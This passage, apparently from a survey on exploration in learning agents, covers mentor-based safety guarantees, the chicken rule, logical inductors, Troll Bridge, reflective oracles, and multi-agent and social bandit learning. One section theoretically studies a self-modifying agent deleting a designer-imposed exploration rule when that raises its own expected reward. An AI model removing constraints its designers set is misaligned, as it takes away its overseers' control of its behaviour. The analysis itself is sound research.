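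The 2025 paper derives the reward guarantee from this. One irreversible error can cost at most the reward from all $T$ steps, so if the total excess risk is at most $\delta$, the regret is at most $(T+1)\delta$. Because $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows, regret grows more slowly than $T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret and the number of questions are both of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

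For a million steps, this bound is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when $n$ is large, because the agent has to ask questions throughout the space. They suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of questions.

A harder problem is that the agent must measure the distance between states perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. Their agent also never observes rewards, so unlike Kosoy's, it cannot improve on a poor mentor.

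### What each agent needs from its mentor

All four guarantees depend on the mentor's conduct, but they require different things and leave different harms possible.

| Agent | What the mentor must do | Harm still possible while the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Follow a policy in the agent's class; avoid the harms that exploration might otherwise cause | Any action that the agent wrongly believes is worthwhile |
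| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Never lower the best long-run value; sometimes take an optimal action in every state | Traps, if the true hypothesis is missing or the agent discards it |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Never cause the harmful event, even after taking over from another policy | Harms too complex for the chosen $L$, harms with enough precedents, and unsafe successors |
| Help-seeking agent (Plaut and colleagues) | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class; act in ways that carry over to similar states | The mentor's own mistakes, and dangerous states that the agent takes for familiar ones |

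## Forced exploration in agents that reason about themselves

AIXI has a prediction, possibly a wrong one, for what would follow any action, including actions it will never take. An agent that also predicts its own actions evaluates an action by predicting what would be true if it took that action, but it has no definite prediction if it is certain that it won't take the action.

Suppose the agent estimates the payoff $U$ of an action $a$ by conditional expectation,

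$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[U\cdot 1_a]}{P(a)} ,$$

where $1_a$ is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. If $P(a) = 0$, the fraction is 0/0, so the agent can believe anything about $a$. If it believes that $a$ would turn out badly, it never takes $a$ and never finds out otherwise. *Musings on Exploration* points out that low probabilities cause trouble too, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If $P(a) = 0.001$, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.5.

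Some decision theories therefore add a rule that makes the agent take actions it is too sure it will not take.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

In proof-based decision theory, the agent knows its own source code and the rules of its problem. It searches for proofs of statements like "if I take this action, I get 10", usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search as one of two attempts to formalize reasoning about logically impossible alternatives, such as an action that a deterministic program provably does not take.

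An agent that reasons about its own actions can go wrong because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent can take either 5 or 10 dollars, and starts by looking for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that if it takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0. If it finds a proof, it takes the 5. Both claims are then true, the second only because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if the pair is provable, it is true, and PA can prove this. Löb's theorem says that whenever PA can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of the pair and takes the 5.

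The "chicken rule" blocks this argument. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. A proof of the pair no longer guarantees that the agent takes the 5, because the rule might make it take the 10. PA could rule that out only by proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do if it is consistent.

If PA is consistent, the rule is never triggered, because a proof that the agent will not take the 10 would make the agent take it, and PA would then be inconsistent. Some agents follow the rule even though it is not in their code. If an agent chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove, then a proof that it will not take some action also lets it prove that the action would bring the highest possible payoff, so it takes that action.

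### Bets that never settle

A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a program will do. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement proves true. The prices serve as probabilities, and the inductor sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

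In logical-inductor decision theory, the agent uses these prices to estimate the payoff of each action, conditional on taking it. If the agent doesn't take an action, bets on its result never settle. A trader with enough money can therefore keep the agent from trying a good action by betting that it would turn out badly, without ever losing the bet.

To prevent this, the agent takes an action whenever it assigns a probability below some small $\varepsilon$ to doing so. Another version explores whenever the self-referential sentence "the inductor gives this sentence a probability below $\varepsilon$" is true. The sentence would be false if its probability were clearly above $\varepsilon$ and true if it were clearly below, so the probability stays near $\varepsilon$ and the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore.

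This exploration must continue forever. *density zero exploration*, which presents an idea of Garrabrant's, considers an agent that explores with probability $2^{-n}$ on its $n$-th decision. The chance that it explores at all after the tenth decision is only about one in a thousand, so a rich enough trader can outlast the exploration. If the probability is $1/n$ instead, the agent explores about 14 times on average in its first million decisions. The fraction of decisions on which it explores goes to zero, but the total number grows without limit, so the trader keeps losing money.

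### Troll Bridge

Even endless exploration can fail if the environment reacts to the agent's reasons for acting. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent repeatedly decides whether to cross a bridge. It gets 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing safely. But if it crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0.4 for crossing, which it gives as much weight as one observation. Since staying pays 0.5, it stays. Eventually the exploration rule makes it cross, the troll destroys the bridge, and the estimate falls to 0.2. After the second forced crossing the estimate is 0.13, and after the tenth it is below 0.04. The agent never chooses to cross, although every crossing it chose would pay 1. If the rule fires on 1% of rounds, the agent averages 0.495 per round.

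An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.6 crosses by choice, gets 1, and keeps crossing. So the exploration rule confirms a bad initial estimate, which it was meant to correct. This does not contradict the guarantees for agents such as Inq, because those theorems cover environments that respond only to an agent's actions, and the troll also responds to the agent's reasons for acting.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair because the troll sabotages randomized trials, a basic way of finding out what causes what. A suitable troll could also defeat most standard exploration methods. If an agent overestimates actions it has seldom tried, the troll can strike when that overestimate makes it cross. If an agent adds the value of information to an action's expected reward, the troll can strike when that value is high. By the same reasoning, a troll could target the learning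 component of the Gittins index, so even Bayes-optimal exploration is not immune. The post suggests that people would probably fail too if the troll struck whenever they thought of doing something unusual just to see what happened.

### A proof that the bridge will fall

A second version of the problem is harder to dismiss because the agent refuses to cross the bridge regardless of its initial estimate. Abram Demski presents it in the online post *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

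The agent's probabilities respect logic, so it is certain of anything it can prove. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if they are equal. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0. With the payoffs used above, the agent can reason as follows:

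1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays 0, and I cross anyway.
2. I would then expect 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so I cannot have crossed because it looked better. My probability of crossing must have been 0.
3. In that case the troll destroys the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. So if I can prove that crossing pays 0, then crossing pays 0. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing pays 0.

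The agent therefore stays. Demski notes that the size of the loss makes no difference. Even if a destroyed bridge had a payoff of 0.4999, the agent would give up a likely payoff of 1 to avoid losing 0.0001, because the agent is certain the bridge would fall. Changing how the agent breaks ties between equal payoffs doesn't help either, since one can change the troll to match.

Demski finds it understandable that a purely proof-based agent refuses to cross. In that version, the troll destroys the bridge if PA is inconsistent, and the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent. But an agent that works with probabilities should be able to judge the risk small and cross. An exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. Demski states this last result without proving it.

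One reader replied that the reasoning looks sane when put differently: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means my logic is inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move should work out its consequences without assuming that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it. Demski's objection seems right for the probabilistic agent, which has no evidence against the bridge apart from its own refusal to cross. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues can get stuck similarly, because they too treat a departure from their usual behavior as bad news about the world.

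Dropping the chicken rule would not solve the problem, because the false proofs it blocks are much more common than trolls. Demski suggests that agents may need a different account of what would happen if they acted otherwise, or that the problem may be too hard. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) defends conditional expectations as the right way to evaluate actions, arguing that any agent that departs from them would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. It still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

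### Would an agent keep the rule?

*Musings on Exploration* rejects exploration rules for reasons unrelated to the troll. One is that exploring can lead the agent into a trap. This danger doesn't show up in logical-inductor decision theory, which scores every round separately, so no action can ruin later rounds. Another reason is that such a rule makes for an awkward criterion of choice, since the agent maximizes expected utility except when the rule forces it to explore.

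The post also predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove the rule. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a known arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm with a 5% chance of giving 1 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent expects to lose reward by trying the unknown arm, so it would delete a rule that forced it to, if deletion carried no penalty. If the unknown arm does give 1, the agent that deletes the rule gets half the reward it could have had, forever. So the agent's choice to delete the rule doesn't show that its designers should welcome the deletion.

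A commenter below the post doubted the prediction, arguing that an agent would keep exploring if it could see that exploration was useful. The chicken rule never has to be triggered, so keeping it does the agent no harm, and without it the agent could no longer reason about the actions it doesn't take. The commenter thought an agent might even rely on the rule in general but decide not to apply it in cases like Troll Bridge.

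This reply is convincing for the chicken rule but less so for exploration that actually happens. By AIXI's own beliefs, an added rule can only make things worse. An agent with a logical inductor, however, has unreliable estimates for untried actions unless it explores, so it might value the rule as a way to keep those estimates meaningful. The commenter also warned against applying conclusions about proofs to probabilities, since Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95".

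Both sides of this disagreement appear in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which tries to prove that an agent that maximizes expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same. The proof requires the agent to always take the action with the highest conditional expectation, which an exploration rule violates. But it also requires the conditional expectations to be well defined, which exploration is meant to ensure. The post calls this a "weird tension" and does not resolve it. The proof also relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit, and its author later became less confident in one of its assumptions.

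### Can a troll target Thompson sampling?

According to *Musings on Exploration*, Thompson sampling may be the only strategy without an exploration step for a troll to target. A Thompson sampler always acts on a hypothesis drawn from its beliefs, so no separate rule ever makes it cross the bridge.

A commenter objected that the draw is itself random and that a troll can exploit it. The post's author conceded that the problem works in a variant where the troll destroys the bridge whenever crossing is not the agent's highest-ranked action.

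Suppose a Thompson sampler thinks that crossing yields a payoff of 1 either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and 0 otherwise, and it gives the favorable hypothesis a probability of 0.3. Its expected payoff from crossing is 0.34, so staying ranks higher. But each round it has a 30% chance of drawing the favorable hypothesis and crossing, and when it crosses, the troll destroys the bridge. The probability of that hypothesis then drops to about 0.05, and every further crossing divides its odds by 9. The sampler crosses less and less often, and the troll destroys the bridge each time. If the sampler had started with a probability of 0.6, crossing would have ranked first, and the troll would have left the bridge intact.

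Thompson sampling therefore offers no special protection. The troll only needs to distinguish crossings the agent makes because its overall beliefs favor them from crossings it makes for any other reason.

### Learning from simpler agents

According to another comment, an agent can benefit from exploration while doing little of it, because similar but simpler agents do most of the exploration that a logical-inductor agent learns from. An agent with a brain of size $10^{1000}$ can simulate one with a brain of size $10^{999}$ facing the same choice, and see how that agent's action affects its payoff. This would let an agent learn about a decision that it faces only once. Each agent has some chance of exploring in a way that leads to irreversible harm, but few will. Kosoy's series of increasingly powerful learners relies on a similar idea.

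The post's author replied that this does not make any agent explore less. Suppose 1,000 simpler agents each have a 1% chance of trying a fatal action. About ten will try it, which gives the next agent plenty of evidence. But under the standard rule, the next agent also has a 1% chance of trying it, however much it has learned from the others. To benefit fully, it would need a rule that accounts for what other agents have found.

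Forced exploration has another drawback, even when nothing is dangerous. *Predictable Exploration* describes both the chicken rule and the logical-inductor rule as ways for an agent to cut the logical links between its action and anything that might predict it. This removes false links, but it can also remove useful ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a partner may cooperate only if there is a short argument that the agent will cooperate too. An agent that acts against every such prediction cannot offer that assurance.

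## Exploration when other learning agents are present

For each player in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the rules and the other players' policies form a single environment, which returns an observation and a reward for each action. The earlier theorems therefore apply to each player separately, provided that this environment is in the class of environments the player considers.

When the other players are learners of the same kind, it is hard to ensure that an agent's model class contains the true environment. For example, AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the class.

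### The grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which all players know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player follows a policy that is Bayes-optimal given its beliefs about the others. If those beliefs give some probability (a "grain of truth") to the policies the others actually follow, play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

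Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is always another policy of this kind, because a player should defect shortly before it expects the other to, and should keep defecting once cooperation has ended. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither considers.

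Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if player 2 starts to consider player 1's policy, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Player 1 then has to consider that new policy, which changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. From the start, the class has to contain the best policies for players who hold beliefs over that class.

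Kalai and Lehrer's players need no extra exploration to reach equilibrium play, even though they may never correct false beliefs about moves they don't make. For example, a player may cooperate only because it wrongly expects endless retaliation for a single defection. The players then make the same moves as in an equilibrium in which that retaliation would really happen. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such an equilibrium always exists in these games. Their result therefore describes the players' observed moves, and a player may still do worse than it could against its actual opponents.

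### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class with a grain of truth by using a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

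This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the correct answer would always be no. If the oracle answered yes less than half the time, the correct answer would always be yes. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time.

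Some programs never produce an output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to one output or another, so every program with access to the oracle defines a proper environment. One can therefore list all these environments, which is impossible for the computable environments alone.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose its actions. If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.6 - 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal.

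The resulting class contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class, and environments that include Bayes-optimal agents with beliefs over the class. Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds tables of answers, where the $k$-th table covers the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It checks that each table is consistent by running the programs the questions refer to for $k$ steps, then tries to extend the table, and backtracks if no extension works. Since there are only finitely many tables of each size, every answer eventually settles.

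Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no such class existed. One of them, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have the same value, so rational players do not randomize, and either could exploit the other after learning to predict it. Rational players therefore cannot both learn to predict each other.

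Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This resolves the contradiction but relies heavily on the oracle, which all the players must share. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

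The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues also corrects the earlier one, which had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied to the new class, and supplies the missing construction and proof. In matching pennies with a discount factor near 0, Bayesian players who know the game come to show heads about half the time, even though they are not required to randomize. They do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

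### When the players do not know the game

If players have to learn their payoffs, they can hold false beliefs about the reward from an action they have not tried. The earlier argument then fails, because the outcome they fear may not happen in any equilibrium of the real game.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins when the coins match, so it wins two-thirds of the time and player 2 wins one-third. Either could win every time by changing its policy, but both have dogmatic priors that lead them to expect zero reward forever after any change.

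With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, player 2 expects at most 0.091 from changing. Once it has learned the pattern, it expects at least 0.30 from continuing if $\gamma = 0.9$. Neither player ever changes, so they never reach an equilibrium, even though both priors give weight to the truth.

Thompson samplers do converge. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response goes to 1:

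$$P\left(V^*_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) - V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) < \varepsilon\right) \to 1 .$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the environment that player $i$ faces, including the other players, and $h^i_{<t}$ is player $i$'s own history. The proof follows quickly from the single-agent theorem. Each player's environment belongs to the class, so the player's expected gap goes to zero and a large gap becomes unlikely. For example, if five players each have an expected gap of 0.001, the probability that any of them has a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 5%.

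Besides the assumptions of the single-agent theorem, the result requires that:

- the players share a reflective oracle, and a program with access to that oracle can compute the game;
- the discount function is computable;
- the weights in each player's prior sum to 1, and a program with the oracle can compute them to any desired accuracy.

Wyeth and colleagues added the last requirement. The weights of a simplicity prior like AIXI's can sum to less than 1, in which case a Thompson sampler might never finish drawing an environment.

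The players converge only to an approximate equilibrium on the histories that occur. They generally do not learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Leike points out that two Thompson samplers need not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and random draws.

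Other players can also create traps. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2/3 per round, mutual defection pays 1/3, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. If the partner retaliates forever after any defection, a single exploratory defection eventually halves the reward the agent can get per round. From then on, defecting is the best response, so the agent's gap is zero, which counts as success under the theorem.

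### When a partner may be a copy

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents can reach a different kind of equilibrium because they treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical agents may both cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if each believes the other will make the same choice it does. Neither sees anything that contradicts this belief. Mutual cooperation is then a subjective embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

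In a repeated game with known payoffs, embedded Bayesian agents converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind if their beliefs include the truth and give every possible action a positive probability. The second condition prevents division by zero, which forced exploration is also meant to prevent.

Meulemans and colleagues also show how such agents could come to cooperate without knowing at first that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round and assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a known distribution. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this distribution defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

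$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k} .$$

With the payoffs above, cooperation becomes the better choice once this probability exceeds 1/2. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$, where 0.05 is the weight of policies that would defect forever. The agents defect for four rounds, after which the probability is 0.504, and then cooperate forever. If those policies had weight 0.2 instead, the probability would never exceed 0.36, and the agents would defect forever.

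In the second case, a single round of cooperation would provide strong evidence, because a copy would cooperate in the same round. But agents that care only about the current round have no reason to give up reward now for that evidence. A simplicity prior might make the test unnecessary by favoring a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents.

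If all the agents have the same prior, they converge to play that resembles an approximate "embedded equilibrium". This is stricter than a subjective equilibrium because every agent's possible deviations are evaluated by a common standard instead of by that agent's own beliefs. When the agents also have to learn the game, they are guaranteed to converge only to subjective equilibria, and dogmatic beliefs can make any deterministic behavior a subjective equilibrium.

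### Exploration as a shared good

People often learn from one another's results, as when users of an AI system share which prompts worked. The person who tries something new risks a poor result, but everyone who comes later can benefit from knowing how it turned out.

Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and a second arm has a 0.05 probability of being one that always pays 1 and otherwise always pays 0. Agents arrive one after another, each with 10 rounds to play and full knowledge of earlier results. If the first agent tries the unknown arm once and then keeps the better one, it expects to earn 4.775, compared with 5 from the known arm. Trying the unknown arm would lose it 0.225 on average, so it doesn't, even though the information would be worth 0.25 on average to every later agent. Each later agent faces the same choice, so none ever tries the unknown arm.

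More generally, an agent with $m$ rounds tries the unknown arm only if the probability that it is good exceeds $1/(m+1)$. With 10 rounds, the threshold is 1/11, the same as for a single agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. A long series of short-lived agents therefore explores no more than one impatient agent.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that such failures are typical. In their model, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agents share a Beta prior for each arm. Each agent controls an episode of $m$ rounds and sees everything that happened before. It can skip a round for a reward of 0, and every pull carries a small penalty. The agent maximizes its expected utility, which can be any non-constant function of its rewards that ignores their order and never decreases when a reward rises,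 such as their sum, maximum or minimum.

For any such prior under which one arm initially looks better, any fixed $m \ge 2$ and a low enough cost, there is a positive probability that the other arm is in fact clearly better but the agents pull it only a few times. Expected regret after $T$ episodes, compared with agents who know both rates, is therefore at least

$$c_0\,(T - N_0)$$

for some positive constant $c_0$ and some constant $N_0$.

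The proof uses the case where the better arm has an unlucky start. Suppose $m = 5$ and the agents initially estimate the arms' rates at 2/3 and 1/2, as if they had seen one win on the first arm and nothing on the second. If the second arm loses its first five pulls, its estimate falls to 1/7. Even four wins in a row would raise it only to $5/11 \approx 0.45$. As long as the first arm's estimate stays above that, no agent has a reason to return to the second arm, because it could not learn enough in one episode to change its mind.

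Such a start may be rare. If the second arm's true rate is 0.8, the probability of five losses in a row is about 1 in 3,000. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure also shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Regret still grows linearly for any fixed $m$, but it may grow very slowly when episodes are long.

Banihashem and colleagues describe several cases in which self-interested agents do explore enough. In one, rewards are deterministic and each agent has two rounds but cares only about the better of its two rewards. The first agent therefore tries both arms. Even agents with a single round can learn well in some problems with many nearly optimal arms, or when rewards depend linearly on the agents' circumstances and those circumstances vary enough.

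They also write that learning cannot fail when agents live forever, because each could eventually find the best arm alone. This claim is too strong if agents discount future rewards, as they do in the models cited. Rothschild's seller lives forever and may still settle on the less profitable price. Agents who live forever but discount future rewards also have an incentive to wait for others to experiment.

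Banihashem and colleagues conclude that exploration must be externally driven even when agents do some exploring of their own. Other researchers have studied how a platform can give users an incentive to explore. In the example with 10 rounds, paying the first agent slightly more than 0.225 to try the unknown arm would be enough, and the expected benefit to the second agent alone would cover the cost.
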